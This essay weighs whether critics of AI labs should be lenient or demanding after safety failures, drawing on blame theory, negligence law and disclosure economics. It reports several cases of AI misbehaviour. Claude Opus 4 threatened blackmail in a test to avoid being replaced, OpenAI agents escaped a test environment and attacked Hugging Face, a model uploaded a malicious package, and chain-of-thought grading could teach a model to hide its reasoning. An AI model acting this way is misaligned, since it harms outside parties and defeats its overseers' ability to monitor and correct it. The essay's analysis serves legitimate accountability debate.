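# Leniency or accountability: how public criticism of AI labs' safety failures affects disclosure and fixes

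## What the dispute is about

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, sometimes make safety mistakes. A test goes wrong, a training run departs from its plan, or a model does something its makers did not intend. Some mistakes become public because the company reports them, and others because outsiders find them. Researchers, journalists and politicians disagree about how hard to criticise the companies. Some favour leniency because of the conditions the companies worked under or because they were open about the mistake. Others want accountability, which means that the company should explain the failure, face consequences for it and show that it has fixed it.

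An error that Anthropic reported in 2026 drew both criticism and thanks from the same critic. While training its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company had accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to the system that scored its behaviour, in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research, a group of outside safety researchers, published a response titled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Near the top, the writer thanks Anthropic for reporting the problem openly enough for outsiders to examine it. Some people would have criticised Anthropic without thanking it, and others would have chosen a milder title.

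### Labs, system cards and post-mortems

Most people in the field call these companies labs, a word that fit them better in an earlier period. Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that there was still room at the time for work without a commercial application. The same article describes today's labs as businesses with profit motives and deep ties to the world's richest corporations. The word matters a little to the dispute because readers who picture a university laboratory may be more patient with these companies than they would be with, say, an airline.

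When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, or model card, which reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and known problems. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 ran to 120 pages. The card described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it, and frequently threatened to expose the engineer's affair. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable. During Google's delay, outsiders could not tell whether the company had done any safety testing, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

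A post-mortem is a written account of a safety incident, with a timeline, causes and corrective steps. A safety incident here is any event in which a model or a lab's process caused harm, or departed from what the lab intended in a way that could have caused harm. In a blameless post-mortem, the writers look for faults in the system, and the company does not punish individuals who report their part in the incident. Either kind of post-mortem can include voluntary disclosure, in which a lab reveals a failure that no law or outside discovery forced it to publish. The disclosure lag is the time between when a lab learns of an incident and when it tells those affected or the public.

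### How labs train and watch their models

Labs shape much of a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scorer rates each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be an ordinary program that checks whether code runs. It may also be a second language model, called a grader, which reads the transcript of an attempt and produces a score that feeds into the reward, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains. If behaviour that nobody meant to reward earns a high score, the model tends to do more of that too.

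Current models usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* says that the process behind an output is often easier to evaluate than the output itself. Reading the chain of thought only helps, however, if it reflects how the model reached its answer. If a grader sees the chain of thought and penalises signs of misbehaviour in it, training may teach the model to leave out incriminating reasoning while still misbehaving. A lab that wants to rely on the chain of thought therefore has to keep it from the grader, which Anthropic failed to do in at least one case.

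An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out long tasks with little human input. Its mistakes can affect people who never chose to use it. Anthropic disclosed one incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, while repeatedly writing in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation.

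### Who criticises labs, and what they can see

Among the labs' critics, outside evaluators get closest to the models. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that an outside group tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model the group had encountered, and advised against releasing it. Few other critics can give such a warning before a launch. But evaluators depend on the labs for access, and the labs do most of the testing themselves. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

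Researchers who write on forums such as LessWrong work mainly from what labs publish. Many know the engineering well, and they compare successive system cards more patiently than almost anyone else, but they can't see the organisational causes of an error. For example, the appendix to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* offers a plausible explanation, that teams worked in parallel with nobody in charge of the whole, but the writer introduces it as wild speculation.

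Journalists reach a far larger audience and can get people to talk. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reported a complaint from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written papers with senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said labs have many times run models internally without safeguards. The public may learn little about this from a system card that describes a released product.

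Staff at rival labs know what is technically feasible, so they can tell whether a bug came from bad luck or carelessness. They also compete with the company they are judging. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger Zvi paraphrases an attitude he has met at Anthropic as a belief that its people will muddle through because they run things better than "those other idiots".

Among the critics, former employees have seen the most. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned in 2026. In his essay, he wrote that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he charges that OpenAI reacts to problems only once they emerge, and his examples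 include the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Speaking up is riskier for current employees. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the same time, citing a breach of trust that it would not describe. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, took the firings as evidence of the dangers of self-policing.

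Legislators and regulators usually get involved late and know less about the engineering, but they can demand documents. According to *Profitable Panic*, in the autumn of 2026 the Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced a bill on accountability for AI agents.

### Deserving blame and the effects of blaming

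When these critics argue about how harsh to be, they often confuse whether the lab deserves blame with what effect blaming it will have. *The Nature and Significance of Blame* (Brink and Nelkin, 2024) points out that it can be inappropriate to blame people who are blameworthy, for instance when blame would be counterproductive or when the person blaming is guilty of the same fault, as rivals' staff may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) illustrates how someone can judge an act wrong without blaming the person who did it. A criminal can recognise that a partner's crime was wrong but admire how skilfully the partner carried it out.

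Whether a lab deserves blame is a question about the past. It depends on what the staff knew, what they could have done about it and what the company had promised. Causing the harm is not enough. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of somebody who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it but may not be to blame. Whether a lab with a bug in its training code resembles that person depends on whether ordinary checks would have caught the bug. A lab is also a company with many employees, and it is not obvious how blame should fall on it for a decision that no single person made. Philosophers mostly set this difficulty aside when they write about individuals.

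The second question is about the future, and some philosophers have thought it the only one worth asking. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking where a reward or punishment should be applied to be effective, and J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. R. Jay Wallace objected that this view leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which concerns the wrongdoer, and brings in anyone else our response might influence. The view may well fail as an account of blame for that reason, but critics of AI labs do influence others besides the lab they criticize. When they attack something Anthropic has disclosed, people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the criticism too, and what those labs then decide to publish may matter more than anything Anthropic does. Opponents of the forward-looking view also object strongly that, taken alone, it could in exceptional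 cases justify treating people known to be innocent as blameworthy. For example, it could justify harshly attacking a careful lab to frighten careless ones.

Whether a lab was at fault and how harshly to criticize it are separate questions. Someone may think that Anthropic was careless with Mythos and still advise a mild response, because a harsh one might teach other labs to leave such errors out of their system cards. Someone else may think that nobody could fairly have expected the engineers to spot the bug, but still want a public outcry because it gets somebody assigned to write the missing test.

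Reasons for giving a lab slack can also be about what the lab deserves or about what leniency will achieve. "They were short of time" is an excuse, and if it is a good one, the lab doesn't deserve blame, whatever blame might achieve. "They told us about it" is mostly not an excuse, since a lab that admits carelessness was still careless. It is a reason for leniency only if leniency encourages labs to disclose their failures.

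### From silence to condemnation

Critics have more than two options. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose view Brink and Nelkin discuss, holds that we ought to use a gentler response than blame if it would achieve the aims of blame better. The gentlest response to an AI lab's safety failure is silence. Some people keep silent for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. For example, many who work on AI safety hope to join a lab one day and don't want to annoy a potential employer.

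Critics can also comment privately. In its published review of an OpenAI document, Redwood Research invites staff at frontier companies to get in touch if they would like similar reviews. A lab can show a private reviewer material that it would never publish, and asking for a review does not harm its reputation. But outsiders cannot tell whether the lab acted on the advice.

In public criticism that credits the disclosure, the critic praises the reporting and faults what the lab reported. The post on Anthropic's training error is a careful example. Besides thanking Anthropic, the critic concedes that the company did not rely much on chains of thought in its risk assessment, so the errors should not be taken to represent its safety work in general. The critic then demands that Anthropic treat the errors as evidence that its development processes are not reliable enough, and fix them while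 failures still harm only its reputation. Zvi does the same more briefly when he calls the misalignment reports from OpenAI and Anthropic "good things" and says that their contents point to deep problems.

Critics who condemn a lab give it no such credit, or give that credit no weight. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety led the release of the MisAnthropic Statement, an attack on the company's risk-taking. It now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter. The statement was aimed at the company's overall direction rather than a single incident, and its timing suggests that the organisers wanted investors to notice.

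### The case for slack and the case for accountability

Those who favour leniency point out that outsiders learn of many failures only because a lab looked for them and published the results. Anthropic built the blackmail test itself. Headlines then focused on scheming, people on social media turned on the company, and Goldman thought it likely that other labs would disclose less to avoid the same reaction. David Manheim, whom Zvi quotes in *Claude 4 You*, imagined that only one car company publicly tracked the deaths and injuries its cars caused. It would look monstrously unsafe, but it would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down. Zvi says OpenAI's o3 would behave the same way as Anthropic's model with far less provocation, yet people were angry at Anthropic, which had reported the problem, and not at OpenAI. Lab staff also work fast, on systems that nobody fully understands,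 and some incidents turn out to be less serious than they first appear. *Profitable Panic* gives the example of a false murder tip that an Anthropic model submitted to a website, where it went to the spam filter. On this view, harsh criticism is often unfair, and even when it is fair, it may deprive the public of its best source of information.

Those who favour accountability reply that the labs chose their pace and have a commercial interest in what they reveal. If transparency is the only viable check on labs without binding regulation, as Transformer argued, then openness is a minimum obligation, and critics who treat it as a favour expect too little. Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of redundancy that one human error does not cause a disaster. By that standard, an honest report of a failure that routine checks would have caught is welcome,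 but the failure still counts against the lab. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career advice group 80,000 Hours, believes that pressure has worked remarkably well for the modest effort behind it, partly because many people inside the labs want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing staff who conclude that they work for the bad guys. He adds that events now move too fast to wait for legislation. Leniency towards one lab also teaches managers at its competitors that failures have few consequences.

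## Time pressure and limited resources as an excuse

After a safety failure, lab staff can often truthfully say that they had to hurry and that nobody had done such work before. But a lab has more control over some shortages of time, money or knowledge than over others.

### The case for slack at its strongest

Some errors are hard to avoid in new work. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026, they reached the internet through a zero-day, a software flaw that its vendor does not yet know about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the flaw was in Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, which the agents had already turned into a message board. Engineers cannot patch a flaw that nobody has found, and few would have expected agents to leave each other notes in a package store. OpenAI's staff also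 had hardly any record of past accidents to study, while staff at a nuclear plant have decades of them.

Labs also compete, and a less careful lab may overtake one that spends weeks checking everything. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) examines a strong version of this argument, which it credits to the blogger Scott Alexander. According to this argument, when people worried about safety criticise those who advance AI, they mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, because people there worry about the risks and take criticism to heart. The argument predicts that reckless companies will carry on as before and develop advanced AI first.

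One excuse is that a lab with a reckless rival cannot be as careful as it would like. Many people in the industry seem to believe something like this. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They would have less reason to ask for government help if they thought their own employers could safely slow down alone.

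### Whether falling behind makes things worse

Grace doubts that labs are in the kind of race the argument needs. She starts from an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds while the other does not takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Then she changes the game to resemble AI. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses ten units, and otherwise the arms race pays out as before. Her rules give one player these expected payoffs:

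| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Now the best choice is to do whatever the other player does. If both hold back, neither gains by breaking ranks.

How far this supports the labs' excuse depends on the risk of disaster, *p*. Under Grace's payoffs, a player who builds alone expects 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 45%. If a rival is already building, a player expects −1 − 10*p* from joining in and −10 from holding back, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90%. Grace says that she made the numbers up and that extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten units. If the loss is 1,000 units instead, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 0.9%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because in this game the disaster is equally likely whether one player builds or both do.

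The excuse that others will build anyway therefore holds up better in Grace's simple game than her general argument might suggest. But it depends on the rival being certain to build and on a second builder adding no danger. Even a lab that believes both has good reason to seek an agreement with the rival, since both do best when both hold back.

The game is about whether to build at all, but most safety failures involve a smaller choice, such as whether to spend another two weeks on checks. Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one of her examples, an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts nothing into safety and is slightly more likely to misuse a victory. If you put everything into safety, your chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero,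 but half of your safety work also benefits the rival. The best policy in the model is still to put everything into safety, because this brings the probable winner halfway to full safety, although most people would expect racing to be the right choice.

Grace thinks these models are probably not very good, and small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer. Still, they cast doubt on the idea that a careful lab harms the world by falling behind. The example also relies heavily on safety work reaching the rival. A lab can make this argument for going slower if it publishes its methods and mistakes, since the rival can't benefit from work that is kept private.

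Grace also rejects the idea that pressing for caution betrays the researchers who build AI. She writes that those researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so safety advocates aren't breaking an agreement by objecting. If advocates fear retaliation, they should say "we might get punished". That would be a practical reason to be gentle, but it would not make the lab less at fault.

### Who sets the deadlines

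Much of the time pressure comes from inside the companies. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The workers said that OpenAI added no security protocols. The reporters saw the messages, but the workers spoke anonymously, and it is uncertain whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack. The emails are still good evidence that employees raised the problem and that executives gave the release date as the reason for pressing on.

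In an earlier case from 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. By 2026, a week of testing before a chatbot launch looks like a modest problem, but the pressure came from the same source.

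Competition gives executives a reason to set such dates. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes OpenAI researchers setting a model to work on a famous mathematics problem after they saw rumours that Anthropic had solved it. Both companies were planning stock market listings that could value them in the trillions. A company that blames competition for its haste should also acknowledge that it chose to compete and expects to profit from doing so.

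The labs also had the resources to do more. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to work on controlling superintelligent AI, led by its Superalignment team. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. But OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, and applied to the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over several years. On that reading, the pledge was a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more chips. Even so, OpenAI announced the team and the pledge together, and it decided how much the team got.

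OpenAI also lost safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, estimated that the number of people working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024). Some had left because they disagreed with the company's priorities. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recalls that Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These figures are old and come from one lab, so they are weak evidence of what Google DeepMind or Anthropic spends today. But when a company says that its safety team was short of people or computers, they are a reason to suspect that it may have given them to another team.

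In reply to Robinson's essay, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI did pause some work and delay a model after the Hugging Face attack. If it could pause then, it is hard to see why it could not have paused for a few weeks when its own employees warned it.

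### The negligence test

Courts have long had to decide how much care people owe when care costs money. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had handled the mooring lines carelessly. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for his absence. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

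B < P × L

The harbour was busy with the war effort, the January days were short, and crews were constantly moving barges. Hand did not accept the rush as an excuse. He thought it made it foreseeable that somebody would handle the lines badly, so the owner should have kept a man aboard during the working day. In his formula, the rush raised P, the probability of an accident. A lab rushing towards a launch likewise has more reason than usual to check its work.

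An example with invented prices shows how the test might apply to a lab. A check on the training code would take two person-weeks, which is also one estimate of the work needed to fix Anthropic's chain-of-thought error. At $10,000 a week, B is $20,000. If the bug would cause a loss of $10 million, the lab has a duty to run the check once P exceeds $20,000 divided by $10 million, which is 0.2%, or one chance in 500. If the check would catch only half of such bugs, the threshold doubles to 0.4%, because the lab should count only the risk that the check removes.

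A lab that counts its own lost sales in full but discounts other people's losses will skip too many checks. The lab might object that salaries are the smallest part of a check's cost. If two weeks' work delays a launch and the delay costs $50 million in sales, the cost of the check (B) is bigger than the loss it could prevent (L), and no probability would make the check worthwhile. But engineers can often run a check alongside other work if a manager assigns it early enough. Many of the lost sales would also go to a rival. That hurts the lab, but the public loses much less because customers still get a similar product, while outsiders may bear a large part of L.

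A lab does not help its case much by showing that its competitors skipped the same check. In an earlier case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tug owners responsible for sending out tugs without working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The formula works less well when nobody knows P or L. Suppose the engineers can only estimate that P is between 0.01% and 5%. The expected loss then ranges from $1,000 to $500,000, so a check that costs $20,000 is a waste of money at the low end and obviously necessary at the high end. A lab in a hurry will be tempted to use the low estimate. After an accident, its critics will be tempted to use the high one, because events seem more likely in hindsight.

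L is often no clearer. When Anthropic's scoring system received its model's chain of thought, no one billed the company for damage. The damage, if any, is that overseers may now trust the model's written reasoning less, and nobody knows the dollar value of that lost trust. For disasters on the scale of human extinction, the formula becomes too easy to satisfy. If L is $10 trillion, a lab owes a $20,000 precaution once it lowers the risk by at least two in a billion. No one can tell a risk that small from zero, so almost any cheap precaution proposed would pass.

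Not knowing P is a poor excuse, however, if the lab could have found out. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, quoted by Axios, that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The company adds that it says this with hindsight, which is a fair qualification because staff at a large company see many odd events that lead nowhere. But two employees had warned about the monitoring before the attack. Looking into a warning usually takes far fewer resources than fixing the whole problem, so a lab that declines to look can't use its ignorance as an excuse afterwards.

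### Trial and error

Robinson's resignation essay, published in The Atlantic in October 2026, criticizes OpenAI's method rather than a lack of time or money. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* reproduces a passage in which he describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He objects to the habit of fixing problems only as they emerge, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

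If Robinson is right, a lab can less often excuse its errors as unavoidable. It may not foresee a particular failure, but if it chose to learn from failures, it chose to let some happen. That choice was tolerable when a failure meant an embarrassing answer from a chatbot, but it is harder to accept now that a failure can mean a model breaking into another company's servers.

Robinson distinguishes two things that OpenAI did not know. One was how to run a dangerous operation with careful planning and layers of protection. He says AI companies don't know how to do this, but other people do. A company of OpenAI's size could have hired the aviation and nuclear experts he never met there. The other was how to make sure a capable model behaves well when nobody is watching. OpenAI could not have bought this knowledge, because nobody had it. In an interview with Ezra Klein that Zvi quotes, Robinson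 called alignment a science problem and said that the obstacle was not resources or effort but that "we don't know how".

The reply from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI also offered a partial excuse for the past. He wrote that safety practices that worked a year earlier, for models with 2025-level capabilities, are no longer enough to prevent serious incidents, and that every organisation needs to raise its standards. Robinson also calls the need for outside experts new, and says that today's systems are far more dangerous than those of six months before. Zvi disagrees with both. He argues that labs should have prepared for the systems they expected to build, and that ordinary safety problems had been limiting AI's usefulness for years.

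Achiam has a point that conditions changed quickly. A critic in late 2026 shouldn't judge a decision from early 2025 as if everyone had already seen agents attack real companies. But the labs cause these changes, and because they run the tests that reveal a new capability, they learn of it before anyone else, often months before the public does. They therefore have less excuse than a regulator for being surprised by the pace of progress.

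Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI until he left in 2024, regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Brundage says the idea may have made sense in the days of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that the method had been a massive success, and argued that if scaling AI much further has now become too dangerous, people will have learned this thanks to iterative deployment. Brundage answered that people mean many different things by the term, and that he had no regrets if it meant getting some real-world experience. He objected to shipping products with flaws the company already knew about, which speeds up shipping but not learning, and he regretted that the term had given a "license to sloppiness".

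Brundage's distinction is more useful than the argument over whether iterative deployment was a good idea overall. Critics can make allowances when a lab learns of an unexpected fault by releasing a system, but a lab that had already listed the fault learns little from seeing it happen to its customers. Roon also does not mention in his defence that the people harmed are often not the ones who chose to run the experiment, as with Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

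### Which shortages excuse a failure

The best excuse for a safety failure is that nobody anywhere had the knowledge to prevent it. No lab can yet guarantee how a capable model will behave unobserved, so it makes little sense to blame one just for lacking that guarantee. But a lab that knows this can still limit what its models can access and monitor them while they work. An undiscovered flaw in Artifactory may excuse the failure of one barrier, but not the lack of monitoring that let hundreds of agents attack another company without anyone initially noticing.

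Ignorance of what other industries already know is a much weaker excuse. It might excuse a lab for a few months while it recruits people from those industries and adapts their methods, since a reactor's safety rules don't transfer directly to a training run. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, much longer than that.

Whether lack of time excuses a lab depends on where the deadline came from. People responding to an attack may have only hours to decide, and critics should forgive them a good deal. Executives can move a launch date, but individual engineers often can't, so an engineer who had two days for a two-week job may deserve no blame while the company deserves plenty. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but found it next to impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving. That speed is a fair defence of Robinson but a poor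 defence of the company.

Lack of money is hardly an excuse for companies of this size, at least when the precaution costs tens of thousands of dollars. A small start-up or a university group might have a better excuse, but under Hand's formula we would still have to ask whether it should have run a risky experiment that it could not afford to supervise.

Fear of a reckless rival is the hardest excuse to judge. If stopping for a year would hand the lead to a company with no safety staff, a lab may reasonably hesitate, and Grace's game shows why it might carry on even at considerable risk. Society has sometimes insisted on delays that did terrible harm. Grace points out that people died while covid vaccines went through trials, and that US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for decades although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. So delay can be a mistake. But a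 rival's recklessness explains only decisions that would have changed who was ahead, and a two-week check of the training code probably wouldn't have.

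## How criticism can discourage disclosure

Suppose that a lab has found a failure nobody outside knows about. If it publishes the failure, it can expect bad headlines, nervous customers and questions from politicians. Call the total cost of all this D. If the lab stays silent, it may pay nothing. But an employee may leak the story, or an outside researcher may come across the same problem. The lab then pays a cost H, which is usually larger than D because the lab now looks dishonest as well as careless. Call the chance of exposure p. A lab that counts only these costs will disclose the failure when

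D < p × H

The numbers below are an illustration and not estimates. They start from a disclosure cost of 10 and an exposure cost of 30.

| | D | H | The lab discloses if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30 | 1/3 |
| Critics become twice as harsh on every lab | 20 | 60 | 1/3 |
| Critics become twice as harsh only on labs that disclose | 20 | 30 | 2/3 |
| Critics become twice as harsh only on labs that hide a failure | 10 | 60 | 1/6 |

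In this model, harshness discourages disclosure only when it falls more heavily on labs that disclose than on labs that get caught. If critics become equally harsher on both, the lab's choice stays the same. Harshness often does fall more heavily on labs that disclose, because critics can attack only what they know about, and much of what they know comes from labs' own disclosures. The anger at Anthropic over its blackmail test raised D but not H, because nobody was angry at a lab for hiding a similar result.

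The model leaves out the benefits of disclosure, such as the trust of customers and of staff who care about safety. It also leaves out timing. D arrives within days, while H may arrive years later, after the manager who kept quiet has moved to another company. And p is a guess, so a manager who would rather not publish can easily guess low.

### Labs that avoid looking

A lab can avoid choosing between disclosing a failure and hiding it by never running the test that would find it. Let U be the loss from exposure for a lab that truly did not know. If D is still 10, H is still 30 and p is one half, a lab that knows about the failure will disclose it, because it loses 10 by disclosing and an expected 15 by hiding. A lab that never ran the test expects to lose half of U. If outsiders are forgiving about ignorance and U is only 15, that comes to 7.5, so the lab loses less by not knowing, even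 if the test is free.

Doubling H doesn't change the decision, because the lab would disclose anything it found and so never incurs H. Critics can change the decision only by being more lenient with labs that report what their tests found, or harsher on labs that should have run a test and didn't. If they treat avoidable ignorance as severely as concealment, U rises to 30, and half of that is 15, which is more than 10.

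Labs also have good reasons to look, since a fault is usually cheaper to fix early. Suppose that finding it early saves the lab 4. Looking now costs 10 − 4 = 6, which is less than 7.5, so the lab runs the test. Then double all the critics' penalties. Looking costs 20 − 4 = 16 and not looking costs 15, so the lab drops the test. The saving on repairs did not grow along with the penalties. Here, harshness that treats every lab alike still leaves the public knowing less, and this supports leniency better than the simple disclosure decision does. (The sum ignores any failures that the lab prevents because it fears the penalties.)

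Few labs would decide outright not to look for safety failures. More plausibly, a manager would give a test a small budget or schedule it for after the launch. Testing also raises the chance that a failure becomes public, because it leaves a written result that any of the employees who have read it might leak.

### What silence tells outsiders

Outsiders can draw conclusions from silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the logic in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it if they choose.

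To apply this to AI, suppose four labs had zero, one, two and three serious failures in the past year. Outsiders know these numbers but not which lab had which. If all four stay silent, outsiders will guess 1.5 failures for each, so the lab with none gains by proving it. The three still silent then average two, so the lab with one failure discloses as well. The last two average 2.5, so the lab with two failures also discloses. Only the lab with three stays silent, and outsiders can infer that it had three.

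The argument that suspicious readers are enough to make labs disclose depends on three assumptions: that disclosing has no downside, that labs can prove what they claim, and that outsiders know each lab has something to tell. None of these assumptions fits AI labs well. For instance, a lab can't easily prove that it had no failures.

In Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), managers sometimes have no information to disclose, and investors cannot tell them from managers who are hiding bad news. Suppose each lab is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three failures, and only half the labs have run the tests that would reveal them. Labs that know they had none or one will disclose. Labs that know they had two or three can stay silent and be mistaken for labs that never tested, so outsiders' best estimate for a silent lab is about 1.8 failures. A lab with two failures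 therefore does better by staying silent. If nine in ten labs have run the tests, the estimate for a silent lab rises to about 2.5, and the lab with two failures does better by disclosing.

It therefore helps outsiders to know which tests a lab has run, even before they know the results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro described tests from which the company had learned a lot but withheld the results. He found several similar omissions in Anthropic's much longer card for Opus 4.5. By Grossman and Milgrom's logic, readers should assume the worst about the missing results. But labs have innocent reasons for withholding some of them. If a test measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the details may be useful to attackers. Readers can't tell whether a withheld result is dangerous or only embarrassing, so a lab can hide an embarrassing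 result by claiming it would be dangerous to publish.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell asked how lenient a legal authority should be towards people who report themselves. Suppose the fine is $30 and the chance of getting caught is one third. An offender who keeps quiet expects to lose $10. If the fine for those who confess is $9.90, offenders will confess, and they are still deterred almost as much as before. The authority also spends less on investigations. But if the fine for confessing were only $2, anyone could break the rule, confess and pay $2, and most of the deterrence would disappear.

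Regulators in several industries reward self-reporting on roughly this principle, but an AI lab's critics would struggle to copy them. A regulator can set one penalty and announce it in advance. On social media, thousands of people each decide how angry to be, so nobody can promise Anthropic that the penalty for its next disclosure will be 9.9.

### A quarrel over Anthropic's silence

After Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, many people on LessWrong thought the company had broken a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities forward. Some had this impression from its employees, and others from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. There was little written evidence, mainly a line in a blog post about what the company did not wish to do. Richard Ngo, who then worked at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, wrote in a thread on the forum that it would be nice if Anthropic explained itself. But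 given how adversarially people treated the information it did release, he added, "I don't blame them for not doing so."

aysja, a pseudonymous writer on the forum, replied that a company building a technology that might cause human extinction has to share its reasoning whatever the reception. If people are upset, "there is more reason, not less, to set the record straight." aysja also thought it backwards to ask critics to hold back so that the company would be more forthcoming, because the public would then be unable to point out its mistakes.

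Ngo replied that aysja was claiming to speak for humanity, when almost nobody wanted an explanation of this particular policy. He said Anthropic's most engaged audience was probably its customers, who mostly wanted more models. He also doubted that telling people to be grateful for criticism ever works. In his experience, trust breaks down as each side hurts the other in many small ways, until one side stops engaging. He asked for more specific criticism.

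aysja is right that a hostile reception does not cancel a duty to explain. Otherwise a company's most unpopular decisions would need the least explanation. But Ngo could accept this and still be right that hostility makes companies go quiet. A duty does not change the costs in the model unless somebody makes the company pay for ignoring it. Ngo's remark about blame runs the two points together, by treating a good prediction of Anthropic's silence as an excuse for it.

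D may also have been lower than Ngo supposed. Another participant in the thread said they would have been much less unhappy if Anthropic had replied that it never meant to bind itself, and that nobody should rely on spoken assurances from its staff, including its chief executive. Few companies would want to publish such a statement, though.

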